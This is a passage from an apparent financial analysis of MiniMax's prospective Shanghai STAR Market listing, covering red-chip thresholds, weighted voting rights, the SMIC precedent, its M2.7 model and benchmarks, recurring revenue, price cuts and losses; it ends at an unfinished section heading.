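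The second half of that argument is weaker for MiniMax, which already has access to investors in Hong Kong. The first half describes the industry well. OpenAI had revenue of about US$13 billion in 2025 and costs of about US$34 billion, according to the 21st Century Business Herald. Even a very successful developer can run large losses, but that does not mean its smaller competitors will eventually make money.

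Another argument concerns what mainland investors can buy. Li Qiusuo, a strategist at the investment bank CICC, told Zan Xiuli of the China Securities Journal that China was among the world's leaders in AI but had few listed companies in the field. CICC has an interest in the matter, since it is one of the two firms that tutored Zhipu. But the shortage is real for investors who want to invest in a model developer and can buy only mainland shares.

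The main objection is that individual investors may pay too much for companies that never become profitable. Under the fifth standard, a high expected market value replaces revenue, so enthusiasm for AI can help a company qualify, and its new shareholders can then lose money when that enthusiasm fades. The two-day fall in MiniMax's Hong Kong shares in June shows how unstable such valuations can be.

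The record of unprofitable companies on the STAR Market is somewhat reassuring. The market had admitted 54 of them by May 2025, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *First Anniversary of the "Eight Measures"* (2025). When the growth tier opened two months later, 32 still-unprofitable companies entered it, which implies that about 22 had made a profit since listing. In March 2026, the Securities Times reported that the tier's 39 members expected their combined revenue for 2025 to rise by 36.7% and their net losses to shrink by 56.9%, and that six were due to leave the tier.

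These figures are less encouraging than they look. The six include the drug company BeiGene and the chip designer Cambricon, two of the group's best-known companies, and a few large recoveries can improve a total while most companies still lose money. The fifth standard's own record comes entirely from medicine, where patents can protect a successful drug for years. An AI model can lose its customers to a better or cheaper one within months. MiniMax itself moved from its M2 model to M4 in about a year.

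The exchange responds by warning investors and restricting who can buy. Xi Junyang, a finance professor in Shanghai, argued in Global Times' *SSE releases guidelines on setting up of a sci-tech growth tier* (2025) that the growth tier would help investors recognise risks. The asset requirement keeps out people with small savings, and the sponsor must check a company's claims about its technology and prospects.

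These measures protect investors from buying without knowing what they are buying, and they are strongest where a company might hide or exaggerate something. They do less to keep investors from paying too much. MiniMax's losses are already well known, so most buyers would learn nothing new from a "U" beside its name, and having 500,000 yuan does not make an investor less likely to overpay.

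## A Cayman company with two classes of shares

The five financial standards suit companies registered on the mainland, but MiniMax Group Inc., the company whose shares trade in Hong Kong, is registered in the Cayman Islands. It registered there on 30 June 2021, according to MiniMax's shareholder circular *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026). Its main Shanghai entity was registered about five months later, so the group legally existed before any of its published founding dates.

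Chinese regulators call such a business a red-chip company. In *创新企业境内发行股票或存托凭证上市后持续监管实施办法（试行）*, the CSRC defines one as a company registered abroad but with its main business activities on the mainland. Most of MiniMax's revenue comes from outside the mainland, but the definition concerns where a company operates, and MiniMax runs its business from Shanghai.

### Why MiniMax would sell "RMB shares"

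A mainland company with shares in Hong Kong, such as Zhipu, can apply in Shanghai under the ordinary standards. In June 2025, an investment banker told the Chinese news site Huanqiu that this path was fairly mature, but that red-chip companies had so far tried to return only through the Shanghai exchange. Red-chip companies use a pilot scheme that the State Council, China's cabinet, opened in March 2018. The scheme lets them sell either shares or depositary receipts, certificates that represent shares held abroad.

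MiniMax's May announcement refers to "RMB shares", so it has chosen the first option. These A shares would be issued by the same Cayman company in which Hong Kong investors already hold shares.

Keeping the Cayman company creates some extra legal work. Mainland shares usually have a par value of one yuan. MiniMax's have a par value of US$0.0001, so all its issued shares together have a par value of about US$35,000. The Shanghai exchange dealt with this kind of mismatch in a June 2020 notice that covered, among other matters, how to calculate a red-chip company's share capital (Mondo Visione's *Shanghai Stock Exchange Releases Notice On Matters Concerning Red-chip Companies* (2020)).

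The accounting rules also differ. The CSRC's *公开发行证券的公司信息披露编报规则第 24 号* (2019) lets a red-chip company use Chinese standards or others that the finance ministry accepts as equivalent. It can also use international or American standards if it publishes a reconciliation with Chinese ones. A company that chooses Chinese standards for its application can't switch after listing.

Shareholders' rights would largely depend on Cayman law. The CSRC accepts this as long as investors are, on the whole, at least as well protected as under mainland law, including in their rights to dividends, a say in major decisions and a share of any remaining assets if the company closes. If a red-chip company controls any of its mainland business through contracts instead of ownership, the CSRC also consults the ministry for that industry, the National Development and Reform Commission and the commerce ministry, which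 could delay MiniMax's listing.

### The thresholds for companies already listed abroad

At first, a red-chip company that had already listed abroad needed a market value of at least 200 billion yuan, as CGTN's *China lowers threshold for red-chip firms to list on Chinese mainland* (2020) notes. Very few companies were that large. On 30 April 2020 the CSRC added an easier alternative, which Mok (2020), in *China Securities Regulatory Commission, Announcement on Arrangements Relevant to the Domestic Listing*, summarises. An applicant must now have one of the following:

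- a market value of at least 200 billion yuan
- a market value of at least 20 billion yuan, together with self-developed and internationally leading technology, strong capacity for innovation and a relatively strong position among its competitors.

Neither option requires a profit or a minimum revenue. Both appear in the CSRC's implementing measures for the scheme, *试点创新企业境内发行股票或存托凭证并上市监管工作实施办法*. The measures cite the registration rules that now govern all mainland IPOs, so the thresholds remained in place after the registration reform. The CSRC also widened the range of eligible industries, which already included AI, but left the other conditions unchanged.

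The rules may become easier to meet. On 3 August 2026 Wu Qing, the CSRC's chairman, outlined support for Hong Kong-listed companies that want to sell shares and bonds on the mainland, according to Caixin's *China Backs Hong Kong Firms for Mainland Listings* (2026). But that support doesn't change the existing numerical thresholds, and MiniMax should expect to have to meet them.

### How far MiniMax is above the floor

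On 29 May, when MiniMax signed with CITIC, its market value was about HK$263.5 billion. DoNews put it at about 228 billion yuan, which implies the exchange rate used in the table, roughly 0.865 yuan to the Hong Kong dollar. The last three rows use the 352,480,183 shares in MiniMax's monthly return for October (271,377,649 Class A and 81,102,534 Class B).

| Date or threshold | Share price | Market value in Hong Kong dollars | Market value in yuan |
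|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2026 | HK$840 | 263.5 billion | 228 billion |
| 1 June 2026 | HK$708 | 222 billion | 192 billion |
| 23 November 2026, morning | HK$97.40 | 34.3 billion | 29.7 billion |
| Upper threshold | About HK$656 | 231 billion | 200 billion |
| Lower threshold | About HK$66 | 23.1 billion | 20 billion |

MiniMax was thus above the upper threshold on the day it signed and below it at the end of the next trading day. Eastmoney's *MINIMAX-W(00100)早盘跌超7%* (2026) reported that the shares fell to a record low on 23 November. By then MiniMax could meet only the lower threshold, and the price would have had to fall by another third to reach HK$66.

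The CSRC, however, uses a company's average market value over the 120 trading days before it applies to join the scheme, converted into yuan at the central bank's reference rate for the day before the application. If the company has been listed for less than 120 trading days, the average covers its whole time on the market. For an application in late May, the average would therefore have included January, when MiniMax closed its first day at a value of about US$13.5 billion, or roughly 91 billion yuan. One day at 228 billion yuan would not have been enough to show that MiniMax met the upper threshold.

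The measuring period has no fixed dates yet because MiniMax has not applied, and signing the tutoring agreement did not set them. If the company had applied in early December, the period would have started around mid-June and included the summer, when the shares were much more expensive. MiniMax sold new shares at HK$268 each in July. The price on 23 November was a record low, so every earlier day in the period would have raised the average, and MiniMax would almost certainly have passed.

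The average also protects the company from a short crash. Suppose its shares traded at HK$97.40 for the first 60 days of the period and at HK$50 for the next 60. The final price would be below HK$66, but the average would be HK$73.70. That gives a market value of about 22.5 billion yuan, so MiniMax would still qualify. A long slump could disqualify it, because the summer's high prices gradually drop out of the calculation and would all be gone by June 2027.

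The floor could change with the exchange rate or with which shares count towards market value. A yuan 5% stronger than in May would raise it to about HK$69. The calculation also assumes that both classes of shares count, which is the usual practice and the basis of the press's figures. If the CSRC counted only the Class A shares that trade in Hong Kong, the floor would be about HK$85, close to the November price. The implementing measures refer simply to a company's market value, so counting both classes is the more natural reading.

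### The conditions that money can't meet

Under the lower threshold, MiniMax must also show that its technology is self-developed and among the best in the world. It can cite M3's results against GPT-5.5 to support the second claim. But Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax used Claude to improve its own models calls the first into question. Anthropic has not proved the accusation in court, and a company can learn from a competitor's outputs while still designing and training its own model. Even so, CITIC would have to give an opinion on whether MiniMax meets the scheme's conditions, and could hardly ignore the accusation.

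The CSRC also has vaguer conditions. It wants companies of considerable size with a good public image and a "stable business model and profit model" (稳定的商业模式和盈利模式). MiniMax makes losses, and its main source of revenue changed from consumer apps to business services within a year. The withdrawal of Talkie from two countries did not help its image. The CSRC could refuse the company on these grounds, or admit it because of its fast growth and the government's support for AI. These conditions therefore make the outcome depend more on policy than the market-value test does.

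### Does MiniMax need the fifth standard?

Because MiniMax is a Cayman company, the red-chip thresholds probably replace all five of the STAR Market's ordinary listing standards, including the fifth, which the press has presented as MiniMax's route to a listing. The fifth standard is at least an option for Zhipu, which is a mainland company.

The implementing measures require every red-chip company already listed abroad to meet one of the two thresholds, so MiniMax can't avoid them by choosing the fifth standard. It also wouldn't gain much from meeting the fifth standard as well, because companies without profits can already qualify under the red-chip thresholds. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's Guideline No. 10 applies to companies that use the fifth standard and has no provisions for red-chip companies.

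The guideline may still influence MiniMax's review, even if the company never formally relies on it. It is the exchange's most detailed account of what makes a model developer technically strong, so officials judging whether MiniMax has "internationally leading" technology would have good reason to ask for the same evidence. MiniMax should therefore prepare for questions about its rankings, model use and legal compliance.

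### Ten votes for some shares, one for others

MiniMax has weighted voting rights. Each Class A share carries one vote and each Class B share carries ten. Only Class A shares trade in Hong Kong.

The largest holder of Class B shares is Alpha EXP, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. It had 62,593,180 of them around the start of June, according to Lei Diwang's *MiniMax receives IPO guidance* (2026). They made up 19.96% of MiniMax's capital but carried 59.98% of the votes. If Alpha EXP kept them all, MiniMax's later share issues had reduced its holding to about 17.8% of the capital and 57.8% of the votes by the end of October.

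The founder, Yan Junjie, has more voting power than Alpha EXP's stake alone gives him. MiniMax's circular lists Yan, Alpha EXP and several other companies together as its controlling shareholders. After the IPO, Alpha EXP held 60.45% of the votes and Yan directly held another 11.12%, according to Lei Diwang. Together they had nearly 72% of the votes with about 24% of the shares.

A yuan offering would barely affect this control, so mainland investors would get a share of any future profits but very little influence. If MiniMax sold about 39 million new one-vote shares, a tenth of the enlarged company, Alpha EXP alone would still have about 56% of the votes. It would lose its majority only after MiniMax had issued about 169 million new shares, nearly half as many as now exist.

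The STAR Market's listing rules have allowed unequal voting since 2019, on conditions that MiniMax appears mostly to meet:

| Condition in the 2019 rules | MiniMax's position |
|---|---|
| An expected market value of 10 billion yuan, or 5 billion with annual revenue of 500 million | About 29.7 billion yuan on 23 November |
| No more than ten votes for each special share | Exactly ten |
| Special shares belong to directors who have contributed greatly to the company, or to entities they control | Yan is chairman and controls most of the Class B votes |
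| Holders of special shares own at least 10% of the company | Class B shares are about 23% of the total |
| Ordinary shares carry at least 10% of the votes | Class A shares carry about 25% |

The exchange has revised the rules several times since 2019, and the latest known revision is from April 2025, so MiniMax's lawyers will need to check the details. Shanghai Stock Exchange's *《上海证券交易所科创板股票上市规则（2025年4月修订）》修订说明* (2025) mainly covers other parts of corporate governance, such as transferring the supervisory board's powers to the audit committee.

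Both markets also limit what founders can decide with their extra votes. Under Hong Kong's rules, every MiniMax share has one vote on changes to the company's constitution or to the rights of a class of shares, on the choice of independent directors and auditors, and on voluntarily closing the company. The STAR Market's list is similar but adds mergers, divisions and changes of corporate form, so MiniMax may have to amend its constitution before listing. Each share would have one vote on that amendment, so Yan would need other shareholders' support to pass it.

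The founders would face another restriction because MiniMax is unprofitable. Its controlling shareholders, directors and senior executives could not sell any shares listed on a mainland exchange until the company made a profit. If the founders' holdings stayed outside Shanghai, this rule would not stop them from converting Class B shares into Class A and selling them in Hong Kong.

### SMIC and the companies that went before

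China Resources Microelectronics was the first red-chip company to sell shares directly on the STAR Market, as the Han Kun lawyers 陈, 张 and 王 (2020) note in *回归之路系列（三）：红筹企业保留红筹架构境内上市*. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, is a closer precedent for MiniMax because it is a Cayman company that has traded in Hong Kong since 2004, whereas China Resources Microelectronics was not listed there at the time.

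SMIC announced its plan on 5 May 2020, five days after the CSRC created the 20 billion yuan threshold, and used that threshold to apply. It moved extraordinarily fast:

| Step | Date in 2020 | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC announces its plan | 5 May | 0 |
| The exchange accepts the application | 1 June | 27 |
| The exchange's listing committee approves it | 19 June | 45 |
| The CSRC registers the offering | 29 June | 55 |
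| Trading begins | 16 July | 72 |

MiniMax had spent 190 days in tutoring by 5 December without applying. Comparing it with SMIC is a little unfair, because the CSRC introduced its usual three-month minimum for tutoring after SMIC had listed. SMIC was also profitable, and the government regarded domestic chipmaking as urgent while the United States was tightening its export controls. SMIC's timetable shows how quickly officials can act when they want a listing, but MiniMax can't assume the same speed.

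SMIC sold its shares at 27.46 yuan each and raised about 46.3 billion yuan, or 53.2 billion including the over-allotment option. Investors valued all of MiniMax at 29.7 billion yuan on the morning of 23 November, well below even the smaller sum. MiniMax could raise only a fraction of what SMIC raised without heavily diluting its shareholders. It could keep the offering small, because the CSRC lets a company count shares sold abroad towards the minimum proportion that the public must hold.

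The drug developer BeiGene is a better guide to how the market treats loss-making companies. It was also a Cayman company listed in Hong Kong, and it was still unprofitable when it joined the STAR Market in December 2021. It raised about 22 billion yuan, but its shares closed their first day roughly 16% below the issue price.

SMIC and BeiGene did not have weighted voting rights. Ninebot, a Cayman company that makes electric scooters, had them when it listed on the STAR Market in October 2020, but it sold depositary receipts and had no earlier listing abroad. Regulators have therefore accepted each of MiniMax's unusual features before, though not all together in any of these three companies.

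SMIC's yuan shares and Hong Kong shares carry the same rights, but their prices can drift far apart because investors cannot move shares from one market to the other. On SMIC's first day in Shanghai, its new shares closed at 82.92 yuan, about three times the issue price, while its Hong Kong shares fell by about a quarter. MiniMax's existing investors could see a similar gap after a second listing.

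Lei Diwang's article suggests that mainland shares might typically trade 30% to 40% above those in Hong Kong. If MiniMax's did, the company could raise the same amount by selling fewer new shares, which would dilute its Hong Kong shareholders less. Those shareholders could not move their own shares to Shanghai to sell at the higher price. The CSRC also bars shareholders in a red-chip company from selling existing shares as part of the mainland offering, so all the money from the offering would go to MiniMax.

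## The M2.7 model and the doubling of recurring revenue

To meet the CSRC's demand for a stable business model, MiniMax now relies mainly on sales to developers and companies. It released M2.7, its newest text model for most of the spring, on 18 March. By late May the company's annual recurring revenue had passed US$300 million, about twice the February level.

### How M2.7 works

M2.7 followed M2, M2.1 and M2.5. MiniMax's technical report on the series, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), describes a mixture-of-experts design. Each of the model's 62 layers contains 256 small sub-networks, called experts. A component called a router scores every expert on how well it suits each token, and only the eight with the highest scores run. The model therefore uses only 9.8 billion of its 229.9 billion parameters, about 4%, for each token.

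Computation depends mainly on the active parameters, so M2.7 costs far less to run than a conventional model of the same size, though it still needs enough memory to hold all 229.9 billion parameters. To test the value of having many small experts, MiniMax used a trial model with 2 billion active parameters and replaced 32 experts, two of them active, with 128 smaller ones, eight of them active. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 19.6 to 24.1, while its general knowledge score barely changed.

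MiniMax trained the base model on 29.2 trillion tokens and then prepared it to work in agents, programs in which a model uses tools such as a web browser or code editor to complete a task in many steps. To create coding exercises, MiniMax collected changes that programmers had made to public projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and rebuilt the projects so that the code would run. The model had to fix a bug, and automatic tests checked that the fix worked and broke nothing else. Such tests can't show whether a whole application is good, so another AI agent clicked through the finished program and judged it against criteria that experts had written.

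MiniMax then trained the model by trial and error, or reinforcement learning, in a system it calls Forge. The model earned rewards for completing tasks, for orderly intermediate steps and for speed. Attempts can take from seconds to hours, and if training used whichever finished first, the early batches would consist mostly of short, easy tasks. Forge therefore lets training use attempts out of order only within a limited part of the queue, for example 30% of it. M2.7 also keeps its earlier reasoning as it works, so it can revise its plan after each result instead of working everything out again.

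For office work and web research, MiniMax trained the series on examples from "a rotating set of strong teacher models", which it did not name. The technique is common, and the teachers could be MiniMax's own models or ones whose licences permit this. But given Anthropic's accusation about Claude, CITIC would have good reason to ask which models they were.

MiniMax at first kept M2.7's weights private, which VentureBeat saw as a sign that Chinese start-ups were moving away from open models. Yan had said earlier in March that MiniMax would keep its open-source approach, according to a Reuters report carried by WIXX. The company published the weights on 12 April, DoNews reported, less than four weeks after the launch.

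### What MiniMax means by "self-evolution"

MiniMax presented M2.7 as its first model to participate deeply in its own development. Researchers on the company's reinforcement learning team use an agent that runs on M2.7. After they discuss an experiment with it, the agent looks up earlier work, prepares data, starts the run, reads the logs and fixes faulty code, while people still make the important decisions. MiniMax put the model's share of this work at 30% to 50% but did not explain how it measured the figure.

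In a separate trial, M2.7 spent more than 100 rounds improving a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. It studied failures, changed the code, ran tests, and kept or reversed each change without human help. Performance on MiniMax's internal tests rose by 30%. Useful changes included better settings for the randomness of the model's answers and a way to detect when an agent is stuck in a loop.

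Here M2.7 improved the software around a model, but its own weights did not change. The term "self-evolution" therefore overstates what it did, though automating this work is still useful to a company that had only 568 full-time employees at the end of June.

MiniMax also tested M2.7 on MLE Bench Lite, a set of 22 machine learning competitions released by OpenAI. Given 24 hours for each of three runs, the model won medals in an average of 66.6% of the competitions, up from 51.5% for M2.5. In the launch announcement, MiniMax ranked it behind only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The later technical report also includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 72.7%, which puts M2.7 joint fourth with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

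### M2.7's test results

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* compares M2.7 with M2.5 and four leading American models of spring 2026. The table shows some of the results and includes only Opus 4.6 from the American models.

| Test | What it measures | Who made it | M2.7 | M2.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Repairing professional software projects | Outside researchers | 56.2 | 55.4 | 57.3 |
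| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Operating a computer through typed commands | Outside researchers | 57.0 | 51.7 | 65.4 |
| HyperTask | Building software from long lists of requirements, about 100 per task | MiniMax | 67.6 | 59.4 | 75.7 |
| NL2Repo | Writing a whole code project from a description | MiniMax | 39.8 | 26.6 | 43.7 |
| MM Claw | Everyday and office tasks for personal agents | MiniMax | 62.7 | 57.6 | 75.4 |
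| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | Outside researchers | 81.8 | 85.2 | 89.1 |

MiniMax ran the SWE-bench Pro tests on its own computers and averaged four attempts. It gave no margin of error, and a gain of 0.8 points is too small to show that M2.7 was much better than M2.5 at repairing code. The gain on HyperTask was larger, at 8 points, but the test is internal, so outsiders can't easily check the result. MiniMax does not seem to have designed HyperTask to favor its own model, since M2.7 trails Opus 4.6 by 8 points there and by only about 1 on SWE-bench Pro.

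M2.7 beat Opus 4.6 on six of the 23 tests in the comparison, tied on one and trailed on 16. It improved on M2.5 in every test except MMLU-Pro. M2.7 was a good, inexpensive model that came close to the American leaders on some kinds of work but was clearly behind them on others.

### Recurring revenue and the accounts

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is a recent month's revenue from subscriptions and usage, multiplied by 12. It shows what a company would earn in a year if sales continued at that month's pace. If a company earns US$25 million in May, its ARR is US$300 million. Its actual revenue for the first five months would be US$85 million if it averaged US$15 million a month from January to April. If customers halved their use in June, its ARR would drop to US$150 million.

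MiniMax's managers said on a results call in March that annual recurring revenue (ARR) had passed US$150 million in February, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax’s ARR tops USD 150 million*. The research firm Sacra estimates that ARR was US$100 million at the end of 2025, and reports that MiniMax confirmed in late May that ARR had more than doubled, which means more than US$300 million if measured from February. Liu (2026) reported in *MiniMax8月年度经常性收入超53亿元* that Yan told investors on 26 August that ARR had passed US$800 million that month.

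The ARR figure covers the whole business. On the August call, Yan attributed about 80% of it to business customers and developers and about 20% to consumers. Yicai cautioned that ARR is not the same as revenue in the accounts. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) does not include ARR, so EY's review of those results did not cover it.

Revenue for the first half was US$116.6 million, or about US$233 million at an annual rate, which seems at first to contradict the May figure of US$300 million. The platform and other business services brought in US$73.9 million, or about US$148 million at an annual rate, less than half the May figure.

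But a six-month average understates the latest month when sales are growing quickly. Caijing's *MiniMax 8 月 ARR 超 8 亿美元，B 端收入占比已升至 80%* (2026) reported that second-quarter revenue was 81.8% higher than first-quarter revenue. That implies about US$41.4 million in the first quarter and US$75.2 million in the second. Four times the second-quarter figure is US$301 million.

MiniMax has not published monthly revenue, but steady growth of 22% a month would produce exactly these two quarters:

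| Month in 2026 | Estimated revenue | Multiplied by 12 | MiniMax's ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | US$11.2 million | US$134 million | |
| February | US$13.6 million | US$163 million | Over US$150 million |
| March | US$16.6 million | US$199 million | |
| April | US$20.3 million | US$243 million | |
| May | US$24.7 million | US$297 million | Over US$300 million |
| June | US$30.2 million | US$362 million | |

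The estimates fit the February figure and fall just short of the one for May. Slightly faster growth in April and May would close that gap, so the company's claim that ARR doubled is credible. Sacra's estimate of US$400 million for April fits much less well. It would require revenue of about US$33 million that month, leaving only US$42 million for May and June together. Sales would have had to fall sharply while MiniMax was reporting rapid growth.

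Unpaid bills are another check on revenue, because a company can inflate it by recording sales that customers never pay for. Customers owed MiniMax US$10.7 million at the end of 2025 and US$39.1 million at the end of June. Each sum is about 1.3 months of sales, using Sacra's year-end estimate and the June figure in the table, so customers were not taking noticeably longer to pay.

The August claim is harder to test. An ARR of US$800 million means monthly revenue of about US$67 million. To reach that from the June estimate, sales would have had to grow by nearly 50% a month, more than twice the earlier pace. Growth may have come late in the second quarter, after the release of M3. If April and May had brought in US$20 million each, June would have reached US$35 million and sales would then have had to grow by 38% a month, still a large acceleration.

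The results for the second half of 2026 will show whether MiniMax sustained its August pace. If monthly revenue stayed at August's level through December, revenue for the year would be nearly US$500 million. In April, analysts expected US$219 million, according to Jain (2026) of S&P Global. A total not far above that forecast would mean that the August pace did not last.

Even if the ARR is correct, it does not show that the revenue is dependable. In the first half, 71% of revenue came from services that MiniMax recorded as delivered at a single point in time, up from 60% a year earlier. Subscriptions are normally recorded as delivered over time, so pay-as-you-go use probably accounted for most revenue. MiniMax also held just US$18.3 million in advance payments for services, less than three weeks of sales at June's estimated rate. Many customers could therefore leave quickly, so the accounts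 do not fully support calling the revenue "recurring".

### From consumer apps to developers

The platform and other business services supplied 28.6% of MiniMax's revenue in 2024, according to Jiemian's *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO*. They overtook the consumer apps in the first half of 2026, according to Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026). Total revenue in that half was about US$68 million higher than in the second half of 2025, and these services accounted for 84% of the increase.

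Revenue from the apps also grew, doubling from a year earlier to US$42.6 million, which MiniMax credited to more active users and a greater willingness to pay. Yan's August figures imply that consumers were then spending about US$13 million a month, up from an average of US$7 million in the first half. Consumer revenue has still become a smaller share of the total because the other business grew much faster.

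The press usually calls that other business "enterprise" or "To B" (to business), but its customers include many individuals. MiniMax attributed the business's growth to paying individual users as well as companies, to more calls to its application programming interface (API), which lets other software use its models, and to Token Plan subscriptions. Caijing reported that MiniMax had more than 2 million business customers and developers by August, about ten times as many as at the end of 2025. If they provided 80% of a US$800 million ARR, they were paying an average of about US$320 each per year.

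That is closer to the price of a personal subscription than to that of a corporate contract. Some large customers may pay much more than the average, and MiniMax did not publish a breakdown. But individual developers can usually switch models more easily than a large company that has built one into its systems, so the move away from consumer apps may not have made MiniMax's revenue much steadier.

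The growth has also made MiniMax less dependent on foreign customers. Mainland revenue rose more than fivefold from a year earlier, to US$45.7 million, while revenue from elsewhere roughly tripled to US$70.8 million. A larger domestic business could make MiniMax easier for mainland investors to understand, but it also means competing more directly with Chinese rivals.

### How much of the growth came from M2.7?

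MiniMax's sales were already rising quickly before M2.7, which was released on 18 March according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026). The company released M2.5 on 12 February, and by the end of that month daily token use of its M2 models was more than six times the December level, KrASIA reported. Token use for coding had risen more than tenfold, according to Sacra.

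Revenue follows the same pattern. ARR grew from US$100 million at the end of December to US$150 million in February, or about 22% a month, and the increase between the first and second quarters implies the same rate. The figures show no sudden jump after M2.7's release, but they are too rough to rule out a modest effect. Even if the model did not start the boom, it probably helped MiniMax keep growing while competitors were also improving.

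Usage data from OpenRouter also point to the earlier model, M2.5. OpenRouter gives developers access to models from many companies through one account and publishes the number of tokens each model processes. In February, Chinese models overtook American ones on the service for the first time, with M2.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the lead, DoNews reported. Use of the Chinese models had risen by 127% in three weeks.

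OpenRouter's figures are imperfect evidence of MiniMax's income. They measure tokens, so a cheap model can rank above a more expensive one that earns far more. They also leave out customers who buy directly from MiniMax. Developers who compare models on OpenRouter are likely to be unusually sensitive to price. M2.5 also had open weights, so other companies could host it and keep most of what developers paid for it.

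Demand for agents explains more of the growth than any single release. A person chatting with a model sends one request at a time, but an agent can turn one instruction into dozens of requests, each using tokens. OpenClaw, a personal agent that became very popular in early 2026, brought agents to a much wider public. MiniMax built its MM Claw test from common OpenClaw tasks, so it clearly saw OpenClaw users as customers.

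Agents also use so many tokens that low prices become more important. Reuters linked MiniMax's first-half growth to demand for cheap Chinese models built on open-source technology. M2.7 suited this market because it had few active parameters. Developers who wanted the best results in spring 2026 had little reason to choose it over Opus 4.6, but someone running an agent all day might accept slightly worse work at a much lower price.

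MiniMax's token use was 20 times as high in July as in January, while the revenue estimates above suggest that monthly sales were only about four times as high. Some of those tokens may have been free or used in MiniMax's own apps, but the gap is so large that the company was almost certainly earning much less per token.

### Cheaper models since June

MiniMax cut M3's price soon after its launch in June. By the August results call, the company was describing M3 as no more expensive than the M2 series, Caijing reported.

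At the end of July the company released H3, a video model with open weights. Users downloaded it more than 24 million times in just over three weeks. Downloads bring in no money directly, though MiniMax said use of its paid H3 service had also risen quickly. Text remained the priority. Yan said in August that text models received about four times as much training capacity as video models.

M3.1 Flash followed on 19 October. It was MiniMax's first new text model in more than four months, according to Caixin's *MiniMax沉寂4个多月后再发新文本模型 大幅降价抢性价比市场* (2026). MiniMax claimed that the model cut the overall cost of use by 70%. The table gives prices in yuan per million tokens. A cache read is text that the model has already processed and can reuse, which is billed at a discount.

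| | M3, input up to 512,000 tokens | M3, longer input | M3.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 2.1 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Output | 8.4 | 16.8 | 4.0 |
| Cache reads | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.1 |

For shorter inputs, the prices of new input and output fell by only 52%, while the price of cache reads fell by 76%. The 70% claim is therefore realistic only for customers who reuse a lot of text. Agents reuse a lot because they send the history of a task back to the model at every step. If an agent read 10 million tokens from the cache, took in 500,000 new ones and wrote 100,000, the job would cost 6.09 yuan with M3 and 1.90 yuan with M3.1 Flash, a saving of 69%. Someone who asks short, unrelated questions would save about half.

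Yan had prepared investors for this in August by setting a goal of cutting running costs with M3.1 to about a third of M3's at launch. MiniMax planned to pass on the savings through lower prices and expected its gross margin, then 17.9%, to improve. The lower prices could reduce revenue, because after a 70% cut a customer has to use more than three times as many tokens for MiniMax to earn the same amount. August's ARR is a poor guide to sales in December, because by then customers had had several weeks to switch to the cheaper model.

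Competitors can cut prices too. DeepSeek released a new model, which it called the best value available, on the same day as M3.1 Flash. Many developers choose MiniMax partly for its low prices, so it has little protection against a rival that offers similar quality for less.

In August, MiniMax was planning a much larger model, an M3 Pro with about 3 trillion parameters, and did not mention an M4. The M4 it announced in December is only slightly smaller, so it may be the same project under a new name. M4 uses nearly seven times as many active parameters per token as M2.7, which will make it harder to offer at the low prices that attracted many of MiniMax's customers.

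M4 is too new to show where MiniMax now ranks. M2.5 trailed some Chinese rivals in February, Jiemian reported, and a month later M2.7 trailed the leading American models on most tests. In October, Eastmoney (东方财富网) published the view that competition had moved to coding while MiniMax had concentrated on models that handle several kinds of media. MiniMax gives a large share of its training capacity to text, which suggests it had already begun to respond. If it applies for a Shanghai listing in 2027, officials will be able to judge M4 by several months of use as well as its test scores.

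## Losses, computing costs and cash

MiniMax's rapid sales growth has done little to reduce its losses. The table combines figures from the company's 2025 annual report and its results for the first half of 2026. The figures for the second half of 2025 are the full-year figures minus those for the first half.

| US$ million | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
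|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 30.4 | 48.6 | 79.0 | 116.6 |
| Gross profit | 3.7 | 16.4 | 20.1 | 20.8 |
| Gross margin | 12.1% | 33.7% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | 124.3 | 128.4 | 252.8 | 296.9 |
| Reported loss | 402.2 | 1,469.4 | 1,871.6 | 358.0 |
| Adjusted loss | 138.7 | 112.1 | 250.9 | 293.0 |
| Cash and financial investments at the end | – | 1,050.3 | 1,050.3 | 1,322.8 |

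### Why the reported and adjusted losses differ

Before the IPO, MiniMax's backers held preferred shares that they could convert into ordinary shares or, in some circumstances, sell back to the company. Accounting rules treat such shares as a liability and require the company to revalue them regularly. As MiniMax became more valuable, the liability grew, and the company recorded the increase as a loss even though it paid no cash. Such increases accounted for 85% of the reported loss in 2025.

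The adjusted loss leaves out the revaluation, along with pay in the form of shares and the costs of listing, as MiniMax sets out:

| US$ million | All of 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported loss | 1,871.6 | 402.2 | 358.0 |
| Less revaluation | 1,589.9 | 253.9 | 31.0 |
| Less share-based pay | 24.0 | 6.6 | 28.2 |
| Less listing costs | 6.9 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| Adjusted loss | 250.9 | 138.7 | 293.0 |

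The preferred shares became ordinary shares when MiniMax listed on 9 January, which ended the revaluations. That cut the reported loss for the half-year by US$223 million from a year earlier, while the adjusted loss grew by US$154 million, or 111%. The reported loss therefore fell by 11%.

The adjusted loss is the better guide to how the business is doing, but it makes the results look a little better than they are because it excludes share-based pay, which uses no cash but dilutes shareholders' stakes. Including that pay would raise the loss for the first half of 2026 to US$321 million.

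The conversion also removed most of MiniMax's liabilities, which DoNews noted in June were 343% of its assets at the end of 2025. Nearly all of them were preferred shares, and without those the ratio was about 13%. It had risen to 21.5% by the end of June 2026, partly because MiniMax had increased its bank loans from US$35.5 million to US$133.6 million. That is moderate debt for a company with more than US$1 billion in cash and investments.

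### Why gross profit barely grew

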